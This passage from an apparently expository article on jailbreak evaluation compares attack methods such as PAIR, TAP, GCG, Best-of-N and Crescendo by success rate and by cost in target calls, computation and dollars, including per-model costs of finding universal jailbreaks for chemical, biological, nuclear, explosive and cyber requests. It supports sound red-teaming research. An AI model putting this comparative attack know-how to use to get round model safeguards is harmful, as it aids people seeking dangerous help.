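The researchers tried DJA on 40 open models with 100 requests and no limit on the number of rounds. It succeeded on every request with every model. Their judge scores responses on the same five qualities that guide the search, which may flatter the result. Even so, a rate of 100% everywhere can't distinguish one model from another, and only the cost can:

| Model | Median rounds | Most rounds for one request |
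|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 316 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 31 | 402 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 2 | 926 |

For MiMo-7B-RL, about half of the requests took no more than two rounds, and the hardest took 926. Each round samples at least 30 responses from the model, so the hardest request used more than 27,000 responses.

With a fixed limit of 30 rounds, which Xiu and colleagues used when comparing DJA with older attacks, Llama-3.1-8B would still show an attack success rate of 100%, since no request needed more than six rounds. The median for gpt-oss-20b was 31 rounds, so its rate would be 50% at most. An evaluator who chose the limit based on Llama-3.1-8B would therefore make gpt-oss-20b look far harder to break than it is for an attacker with more time. But setting no limit and reporting only the final rate would hide the fact that gpt-oss-20b took about 40 times as many rounds on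 average as Llama-3.1-8B.

### Does the attacker's skill spoil the comparison?

Defenders of fixed tests reply that an adaptive result measures the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic's figures support this. An older version of the graphical-interface attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6, without extended thinking or safeguards, 7.14% of the time within 200 attempts. The stronger version that replaced it succeeded 85.7% of the time against the same model with the same number of attempts. Anyone who compared one company's result from a weak attacker with another's from a strong one would therefore learn almost nothing about the models.

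Human attackers add further noise. On one task in the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter that can only block inputs has no obvious way to make a model easier to attack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or they had learned from one before trying the other. The researchers warn that average contest rates mix experts with beginners and with people who repeatedly resubmit the same thing. They also say their results for the 12 defences shouldn't be used to rank them.

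The reply has only some force, because fixed tests also depend on the attacker's skill. Using the same prompts for every model holds that skill constant, but it doesn't make the attacks equally suited to every model, because whoever wrote them had particular models in mind. Anthropic says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the fixed prompt-injection benchmark isn't directly comparable with the others, because the contest that supplied the attacks had included that model as a target.

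Evaluators can also hold an adaptive attacker constant. When Anthropic changed to the stronger attacker, it reran Opus 4.5 so that both models faced the same program with the same 200 attempts. This comparison is fair between two Claude models, but would be less fair between Claude and a rival because the attacker was optimised against Claude. Large contests also allow models to be compared, because the same crowd can attack many of them. CAISI worked with Gray Swan and others to analyse a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Participants may still put more effort into attacking some models than others.

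Comparability matters much less when testing a claim that a safeguard is secure, because one convincing break refutes the claim, whoever found it and however long it took. A failed attack doesn't prove the safeguard secure, since the attacker may just not have been good enough. For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends giving human testers full details of the defence. But evaluators need a common measure of effort to say how much harder one model is to break than another. Counting attempts doesn't fully provide one, because a program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few.

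## The case for comparing attacks at equal cost

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the effort an attacker would need to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose rating language models the same way. They imagine two models that each receive a harmful request up to ten times. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying. Both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

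An attacker with limited resources will look for the working attack that uses the fewest, and may give up if every option takes more than the result is worth. A developer can therefore reduce misuse by making attacks require a lot of resources, even if it can't make them impossible. Evaluators also need a measure of cost to compare attacks with unequal budgets, such as Past-Tense and DeepInception.

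Let ASR(C) be the share of requests that an attack breaks when it may spend up to C on each. An evaluator can choose a budget C and compare success rates, or choose a success rate τ and compare the smallest budget that reaches it:

C(τ) = min{C : ASR(C) ≥ τ}

The dispute is over what C should count.

### Counting calls to the target model

He and colleagues prefer to measure attack budgets in calls to the target model, partly because anyone can count them. Companies also limit how many queries an account can send, and may warn or suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones. An attacker can rent more computers to write prompts, but may find it harder to get more access to the target.

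Their protocol, Fair-ASR, gives every attack up to B target calls on each request. The evaluator reports ASR@B and the average number of target calls, counting a failed request as B calls. The average follows from the success-budget curve, because an attacker makes call b + 1 only on requests where the first b calls failed:

average target calls = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed from b = 0 to B − 1

ASR@0 is zero. For the earlier example of three requests, the sum 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 is again 3.3. If two attacks end at the same success rate, the one that gets most of its successes early has the lower average.

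He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. For the seven attacks that use a helper model, they used the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that no attack benefited from a more capable helper. They used Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for classifying harmful text, to judge the responses. The table shows the results with up to 100 calls to the target model.

| Attack | How it produces prompts | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, gpt-oss-120b | Average ASR, five models | Average target calls |
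|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Helper rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight code-style templates | 95.5% | 83.5% | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | Five encodings | 84.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to the text | 96.0% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Helper searches a tree of prompts | 91.5% | 22.5% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
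| Rainbow Teaming | Helper builds a varied archive of prompts | 96.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Helper learns and reuses strategies | 92.0% | 16.0% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | Helper revises after each refusal | 79.5% | 30.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | Helper mutates a pool of templates | 78.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | Helper breeds prompts over generations | 29.5% | 11.0% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
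| DeepInception | Eight fictional scenarios | 56.5% | 0.0% | 24.1% | at most 8 |

Some of the simplest attacks did very well. On average, Best-of-N beat every attack that used a helper except ReNeLLM. A single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using one call per request.

Which attack does better depends on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeds on 60.5% of requests at five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but at 100 calls Best-of-N leads by 96.0% to 91.5%. He et al. found other ranking changes on other models. TAP's early lead is 34 requests out of 200 and Best-of-N's final lead is nine, so the early gap is the more reliable finding. TAP's five-call figure comes from the first five calls of a search that the researchers set up for 100, so an attacker who knew that only five were available might have done better by setting TAP up differently.

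Even when attacks have equal access to the target, their results can depend on the helper model. When the researchers replaced the helper Qwen with Mistral-7B, another small open model, AutoDAN's average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other six attacks with helpers moved by at most 5.1 points. A result on one benchmark may also not hold on another. Rainbow Teaming never succeeded against gpt-oss-120b on HarmBench, but with the same target, helper and judge, it succeeded on 47% of JailbreakBench's requests.

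The five targets date from 2024 and 2025. He and colleagues also ran four of the attacks on newer commercial models, with up to 20 target calls for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. GPT-4o judged these responses, and only its top score counted as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
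| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |

The two attacks without a helper do much worse here. The change of judge explains little of CodeAttack's fall, since its success rate on gpt-oss-120b was 82% under Llama Guard 4 and 76% under GPT-4o. Best-of-N had only a fifth of its earlier budget, so its low rates are weaker evidence of what it could do with 100 calls.

### The work done before a call

ReNeLLM makes very few target calls because it uses other models to prepare each prompt first. A helper model rewrites the request in less obvious words, and a filter model checks that the new version is still a harmful request. If it isn't, the helper rewrites it again. The attack then embeds the result in a scenario and sends it to the target. One target call can therefore follow many attacker calls.

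He and colleagues record attacker calls separately from target calls to show how many each attack uses. To break 60% of JailbreakBench's requests on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. Its average was below 13 because it stopped once a request succeeded. To break 90%, ReNeLLM needed a limit of four target calls and averaged 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed a limit of 82 target calls and averaged 20.0 attacker calls. PAIR didn't reach 90% within 100 target calls.

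Which attack is cheaper depends on the prices of target calls and attacker calls. PAIR makes roughly one attacker call per target call, so at the 60% mark it used about seven of each. ReNeLLM used about six fewer target calls and ten more attacker calls. Leaving aside ReNeLLM's filter, it is the cheaper attack when a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call. That is likely when a small attacker model is used against a large commercial model, but less likely when both models are small.

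ReNeLLM doesn't always need so many calls. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with Mistral as the helper and HarmBench's requests, it reached a 60% success rate with one target call and 3.8 attacker calls, while PAIR needed seven target calls and the same number of attacker calls. Against the three commercial models, ReNeLLM averaged 19 to 26 attacker calls per request, and TAP averaged 45 to 49.

An evaluator can also fold calls into the success rate itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that each extra call gives the target's operator another chance to notice the attack, so later successes should count for less. If a success takes K extra calls and N is the most allowed, it scores

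1 − 0.2 · (K/N)²

A success on the first call scores 1, one on the last scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and the score depends on the call limit as well as on the attack. A success after nine extra calls scores 0.96 if the limit is 20 and 0.998 if it is 100. In Menon and Cheng's results, PAIR's score is exactly 0.8 times its ordinary success rate on all three models tested. For example, a 60% success rate becomes a score of 48%. Their PAIR runs always used all 20 iterations, so every success took the full penalty and the new score added no information.

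### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues put calls to targets, helpers and judges on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs to run a model. A model with N parameters, the numbers it learned in training, performs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. Processing L tokens therefore costs about 2NL. The researchers tested three attacks, with these costs per attempt:

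- **Templates:** 2·N(target)·L(response) + 2·N(judge)·L(judge's input)
- **PAIR:** the template cost + 2·N(helper)·L(helper's input and output)
- **GCG:** the template cost + (128 + 3)·2·N(target)·L(prompt)

The template attack, JailBroken, picks one of eight disguises at random for each attempt. GCG tries 128 candidate strings at each step and also calculates a gradient, which the researchers count as three more passes through the model. For a target with 8 billion parameters and a 100-token prompt, each step takes about 210 trillion operations (TFLOPs), compared with about 4 trillion for writing a 250-token response.

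The researchers' risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken against the average computation used per request, for each limit up to ten attempts. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average computation at the first limit where the attack breaks at least half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten attempts, the researchers record the value as infinite, although a longer attack might have succeeded. The ten-attempt cap matters most for GCG, which usually runs for hundreds of steps.

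Within ten attempts, PAIR broke 75% of HarmBench requests on both Tulu3-DPO (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (4 billion), but reaching 50% took 79.9 TFLOPs per request on the Tulu model and 44.8 on the Qwen model. An attacker limited to an average of 50 TFLOPs per request could therefore break half of the requests on the Qwen model but not on the Tulu model.

The extra compute needed to attack Tulu3-DPO may not mean that its safeguards are better. It has twice as many parameters, so each token it processes takes twice as much compute, even if the attacker needs no more attempts. The same problem affects comparisons between sizes of Qwen2.5. GCG's compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold between the versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. The model grew about 15-fold, which could account for much of the increase. The larger model did resist GCG better,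 since the success rate within ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%. For template attacks, the compute rose only 2.8-fold and the success rate barely fell, from 99% to 94%.

Tulu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released an 8-billion-parameter version after each stage of training. They trained a base model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

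| Stage | PAIR: ASR@10 | PAIR: compute to 50% | Templates: ASR@10 | Templates: compute to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 11.2 TFLOPs | 100% | 9.2 TFLOPs |
| SFT | 42% | not reached | 50% | 52.4 TFLOPs |
| DPO | 75% | 79.9 TFLOPs | 67% | 40.9 TFLOPs |
| RLVR | 79% | 72.4 TFLOPs | 90% | 25.7 TFLOPs |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and became easier to break at both later stages, though it remained far more robust than the base model. GCG's success rate fell from 100% on the base model to 31% after SFT, then rose to 52% and 54% at the later stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have weakened refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. The ordinary success rates already show that robustness declined after SFT, so the computation figures mainly show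 by how much. Breaking half of the requests with templates took about half as much computation on the final model as on the SFT version.

Safety training can also increase the compute one attack needs and reduce the compute another needs. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. PAIR needed 31.3 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on the original and 44.8 on the SafeRL version. GCG, which adds strings that look nothing like ordinary language, never reached 50% on the original but did so with 189 TFLOPs on the SafeRL version. The compute needed to break the SafeRL version with templates also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most.

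The absolute figures need caution. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter judge read an average of about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per response. By their formula, a single verdict would take at least 29 TFLOPs, more than many of their totals for a whole attack. The formula and token counts also imply that judging takes several times as much compute as writing the response, so switching judges could change the compute measured for an attack even if the attack stayed the same.

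Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in FLOPs, and fitted a curve to the results. They compared optimisation-based attacks, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from many samples, and genetic search, in which prompts evolve over generations. Their curve is a saturating exponential, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The simplest curve of this kind is

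S(C) = S_max · (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

S_max is the attack's ceiling, and C₀ sets how fast the attack approaches it. The attack reaches 63% of its ceiling after spending C₀ and 95% after spending 3C₀. An attack with a low ceiling and a small C₀ can therefore outperform one with a higher ceiling and a larger C₀ when the budget is small, but fall behind it as the budget grows.

Wang and colleagues found that prompting-based attacks tended to be more successful than optimisation-based ones with the same amount of computation. To find out why, they started both kinds from the same point and found that the prompting attacks improved the prompt more effectively. Misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so a test set with many misinformation requests would make every attack appear to need less computation.

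### Putting a price on a reliable jailbreak

People outside the field can judge $58 more easily than 80 TFLOPs. In July 2026 the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that measures in dollars how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The price therefore covers finding a method that an attacker can reuse, whereas Fair-ASR and *Risk Under Pressure* measure the resources used on each request.

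The researchers collected 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and encodings, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. To save money, they tested the candidates in three rounds. A candidate first had to work on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. None of the candidates used feedback from the target.

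| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The dollar figures are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would need to try about a twelfth as many candidates. The dollar figures don't include the expert's time.

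Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on one trick are worth less than ten different tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tests candidates one by one. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

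price per attempt × [8 + s · (103 − 8)] × candidates tried × redundancy

where s is the share of candidates that pass the first test. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and rises as they become more alike. Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the first test and the attacker has to try 50 candidates on average. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts, and the total is $17.50. If the successful candidates overlap enough to double the redundancy factor, the total is $35.

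| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

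"Over $14,200" means that the random search found no universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate from this, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. The bound is the same wherever the search failed, so it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or Grok 4.5 is better defended against biological misuse. It also doesn't apply to attackers who use feedback or who need only one answer. In Franco's tests, described above, tree search broke about 5% of individual requests on Fable 5.

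The attacker's strategy greatly changes the cost. Without the first test on eight requests, the cost for Grok 4.5 rises to between $719 and $954 in the four areas where the search found jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their model and always got the same order of models, with Grok 4.5 cheapest to break, then Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the areas is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest area, at $24, but cyber is the most expensive of the four areas for the modelled attacker.

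The automated judge's errors also affect the cost estimates. People who checked a sample of 600 responses found that the judge missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI may therefore have missed some universal jailbreaks, in which case its cost estimates are too high.

### What each unit leaves out

Counting target calls gives a one-line refusal the same weight as a long report. FAR.AI allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 128,000 tokens per response, while He and colleagues allowed their targets between 1,024 and 3,072, so a call in FAR.AI's study could cost far more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out token use and prices. It also leaves out the work of writing templates, so it understates the effort CodeAttack required. Fair-ASR also doesn't yet cover conversations, where the target has to process the earlier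 messages again at each turn.

Counting computation can still miss the work that went into preparing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak spends zero FLOPs finding it. The paper argues that such prompts have limited value because developers will probably block them in newer models. That may be true of exact copies, but FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks by adapting and recombining mostly public techniques.

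An evaluator can only estimate the computation for most commercial models, because their size is secret. Computation is also a poor measure of how much of an attack the target's operator could notice. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then sent them to Qwen3-8B, where the strings succeeded on 15% of the requests within ten attempts. An attacker can run that search on a private computer, so the operator sees only the finished prompts.

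The time an attack takes depends heavily on equipment. On one data-centre chip, Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour to run PAIR or the templates on 200 requests with up to ten attempts each, and three to ten hours to run GCG. That is about 9 to 18 seconds per request for the first two attacks and one to three minutes for GCG. Ten chips working in parallel could cut the wait to about a tenth without reducing the computation. For a person writing prompts by hand, however, time may be the main resource used, and neither calls nor FLOPs measure it.

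A cost in dollars can include calls, computation and wages, but FAR.AI's figures include only what it paid to query the models. FAR.AI warns in its announcement that the figures show how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and aren't a market price. The figures also change whenever a developer changes its prices. If the price of using Grok 4.5 fell by half, the cost of finding a jailbreak would fall from $58 to $29, even though the model's safeguards would be unchanged. To compare costs from different months, an evaluator would have to recalculate them at the same prices, which requires knowing how many tokens each attack used.

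## Does a higher success rate show a better attack or a larger budget?

When a new jailbreak has a higher attack success rate than an older one, its prompts may be better, or it may have had more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons can't show which explanation is right. They liken these comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the standard treatment. More patients survive two years than three, so the new drug could look better even if it did nothing.

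### What two rates must have in common

In their framework, an ASR is an estimate of some underlying quantity, much as a poll is an estimate of how a country will vote. Evaluators fix that quantity when they decide:

- what counts as a success
- which wider population of harmful requests the test set stands for
- what the attacker knows and may use
- how to combine several attempts on a request into one result

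The first three decisions make up the threat model. The last can greatly change the result on its own. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds on a given request. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate (ASR) estimates the average of p across requests. With the best of k independent attempts, it estimates the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chouldechova and colleagues hold that two ASRs can show which attack is better only if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each ASR measures its quantity accurately. A larger test set reduces the random error in both rates, but it doesn't make them comparable if one estimates the average of p and the other the best of k.

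### 392 responses against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation. This attack keeps the request's wording the same and varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. One setting is the temperature, which determines how often the model picks less likely words. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, the gradient search, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

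Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG revised its string of characters for 500 steps, but the target then wrote only one response for the judge.

With 392 independent responses per request, even an attack with p = 1% would score 98%. A score of 89% requires a p of only about 0.6%. Generation Exploitation could therefore be far weaker than GCG per response, despite the 58-point gap.

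However, GCG had the larger computational budget. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens. At that rate, 500 steps take as much computation as 46,000 responses, over 100 times what Generation Exploitation used.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, in which the target responds to 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during a run and any success counts. They didn't run it, but Beyer and colleagues ran something similar on newer models. After 250 steps against Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded on 37% of requests when the target responded once to the final string, and on 79% when it responded 50 times. GCG's 31% in the older comparison would probably have risen a lot too, though it might not have reached 89%.

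### Why temperature raised one rate and not the other

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the generation settings mattered. They used the same 100 requests as Huang and colleagues, sampled 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose steadily with temperature.

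Both results can hold because an average of 20% can come from very different sets of requests. In this hypothetical example, the average stays the same while the values of p spread out between the extremes:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p on 20 of the requests | 100% | 80% |
| p on the other 80 | 0% | 5% |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 20% |
| ASR@49 | 20% | 94% |

Repeating a request doesn't help at the low temperature, because each request either always works or never does. At the high temperature, making 49 attempts at each of the 80 harder requests succeeds on most of them, even though each attempt has only a 5% chance.

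In the replication, raising the temperature also lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly from almost zero for others. The 13B results partly contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that some settings make a model more vulnerable on a single response. The claim may hold better for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-attempt rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

### Repeating the request as a baseline

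If repetition can raise the ASR this much, a new attack that uses many attempts should at least beat sending the original request the same number of times. Many papers instead compare it with a single unmodified request. Junjie Chu and colleagues did this in a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request for the attacks. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. The best attack succeeded 88% of the time, and most of the others less than 60%.

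Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to the same model 50 times each, at temperature 2.0 and without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. They used a different judge, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, but it suggests that many of the 17 attacks did no better than plain repetition.

The 83% probably overstates how often the model gave harmful help, because many of the requests are hardly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Such requests also raise the attacks' success rates, so they don't unfairly favor repetition, but they limit how far a good attack can outscore it.

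The temperature and the judge are a bigger worry. Beyer and colleagues tested plain repetition on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 responses per request and found that success peaked near temperature 1.0, then dropped sharply at higher temperatures as the responses became incoherent. Their judge was built to avoid false positives, while Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier from Huang's paper, which may be more lenient. In the repetition test by Nguyen and colleagues, that classifier gave an ASR of 80%, while their model judge gave 50%. But even 50% is a much higher baseline for a new attack to beat than the 0% from a single response.

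Some attacks succeed far more often than plain repetition with the same number of attempts. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues compared Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, with plain repetition on the same 159 requests, allowing each method 500 attempts per request. Best-of-N's success rate was 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 56% on GPT-4o and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates were 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for repetition, respectively.

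On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending one unmodified request succeeded 0.6% of the time, repeating it 500 times succeeded about 19% of the time, and sending 500 altered versions succeeded 68% of the time. Repetition added about 19 points, and the alterations added another 49. On GPT-4o, repetition reached only about 2.5%, so nearly all of Best-of-N's success came from changing the text. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a tougher baseline for new attacks.

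### A ranking that reversed on Vicuna

When Nguyen and colleagues changed the protocol for two attacks on Vicuna, the attacks' ranking reversed. One attack, DeepInception, uses fictional scenarios. The other, which they call rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request over several rounds.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
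| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points under the original protocol and trailed it by 50 under the revised one. The experiment changed more than the number of responses, so this reversal doesn't show that DeepInception is the better attack once both have five responses.

Rewriting went from five starting points to one and also lost most of its attempts. Each round builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may stay bad, and five rounds of one search aren't equivalent to one round each of five searches. Rewriting also uses extra calls to rephrase each prompt and check for refusals. DeepInception doesn't need these calls, and the revised protocol doesn't count them.

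By a rough calculation, the lost searches could explain most of the fall. If one search succeeds 16% of the time and searches are independent, at least one of five would succeed 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58% of the time, close to the 64% under the original protocol. The same calculation for DeepInception gives 1 − 0.68⁵ = 85% with five responses, well above the measured 66%. The scenario may work readily on some requests and almost never on others, which would explain the gap.

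Nguyen and colleagues ran each protocol once, on 50 requests, and don't claim that the differences would recur. Unmodified requests to Vicuna succeeded 24% of the time with one response, so DeepInception's original 32% was only four requests better than simply asking. The comparison doesn't include unmodified requests sent five times, so we don't know how much of DeepInception's 66% is an improvement over repeated asking.

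### Multi-turn attacks with less room to search

Attacks that unfold over a conversation have more ways to use a budget, because they can retry a message, go back a few steps, or start a new conversation with a new plan. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five such attacks on 159 HarmBench requests under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions, each a message and the target's response. The smaller budget allowed ten interactions, three retries per message and no restarts.

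Each attack has its own judge, and some judges are much more lenient than others, so the researchers also counted the successes that all three judges in the study accepted. The table shows averages over GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models.

| Attack | Plans prepared, generous → limited | Own judge, generous | Own judge, limited | All three judges, generous | All three judges, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
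| Chain of Attack | 3 → 1 | 89% | 68% | 39% | 33% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 → 1 | 86% | 81% | 20% | 19% |
| XTeaming | 10 → 1 | 78% | 55% | 62% | 46% |
| Crescendo | none in advance | 58% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| ActorBreaker | 5 → 1 | 53% | 24% | 34% | 17% |

When each attack was scored by its own judge, ActorBreaker lost the most (29 points), followed by XTeaming (23) and Chain of Attack (20). ActorBreaker and XTeaming normally switch to a new plan when one fails, and Chain of Attack repeatedly goes back and retries. Crescendo, which writes each message in response to the conversation so far, lost nothing.

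The last two columns give the cleaner comparison because they use the same standard for success. XTeaming beats Crescendo by 12 points with the generous budget but trails it by three with the limited one. Even with the limited budget, XTeaming does better on GPT-5, with 25% against Crescendo's 18%.

As on Vicuna, the researchers changed several things at once. The limited setting cut plans, retries and restarts as well as interactions. ActorBreaker has to stop if its only plan fails, even with interactions left. If the only limit had been ten interactions, it could have tried another plan, so its 17% success rate may understate what it can do with ten.

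Zhang and colleagues also ran a conversational version of the repetition baseline. They repeated whole attacks up to 15 times and changed only the prompt writer. XTeaming's followed a new strategy on each run, while Crescendo's used the same general approach every time at a high temperature. Of the requests Crescendo's version broke, most took only a few runs. XTeaming's version improved more slowly and ended at about the same success rate, so preparing a list of strategies gave it no clear advantage over repeating one.

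They then combined Crescendo's prompt writer with XTeaming's rules for revising and retrying. With every attack capped at 20 interactions and scored by the same judge, the combination beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5, its success rate was 39%, compared with 33% for XTeaming and 25% for Crescendo. Crescendo alone did better on the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

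Part of this improvement could still come from extra attempts. Crescendo retries only after a refusal, while XTeaming's rules call for a retry whenever a response scores no higher than the best so far. The combination may therefore use more of its 20 interactions than Crescendo does, even though both have the same limit.

### Separating the method from the budget

Evaluators need to run both attacks on the same requests to isolate the effect of a method, since there is no agreed way to match the difficulty of two different sets. They should also report the result for each request, so readers can see which requests succeed without any jailbreak and which succeed only with the new attack.

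A single budget isn't enough, because a method can be worth more at one budget than at another. Beyer and colleagues' results for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B show this well:

| | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 steps | 22% | 46% |
| After 250 steps | 37% | 79% |

The extra steps add 15 points with one response and 33 points with 50. The ASR rises by 57 points from the weakest combination to the strongest. The extra responses account for 24 of those points (42%) if they are added before the steps and 42 points (74%) if they are added after, and neither answer is more correct.

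Full success-budget curves avoid this problem by showing the gap between two attacks at every number of attempts. They also show where one attack overtakes another, as He and colleagues found with TAP and Best-of-N. Model rankings can also reverse as the number of responses increases. After 250 steps of GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one response (attack success of 20% against 37%) but less safe with 50 (87% against 79%).

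The repetition baseline belongs on the same graph as the attack, with the same generation settings and judge. For an attack with 50 attempts on each of 100 requests, it takes at most 5,000 more responses. Evaluators can also use repeated sampling to test whether an attack's search improves its prompts. Beyer and colleagues sampled 50 responses to the prompts that five attacks produced at each step, and compared the results with those for each attack's first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their first prompts. On two of the models, AutoDAN had little room to improve because its handwritten templates already worked so well. For the attacks that didn't improve, a higher ASR after more steps may mostly reflect the extra responses sampled.

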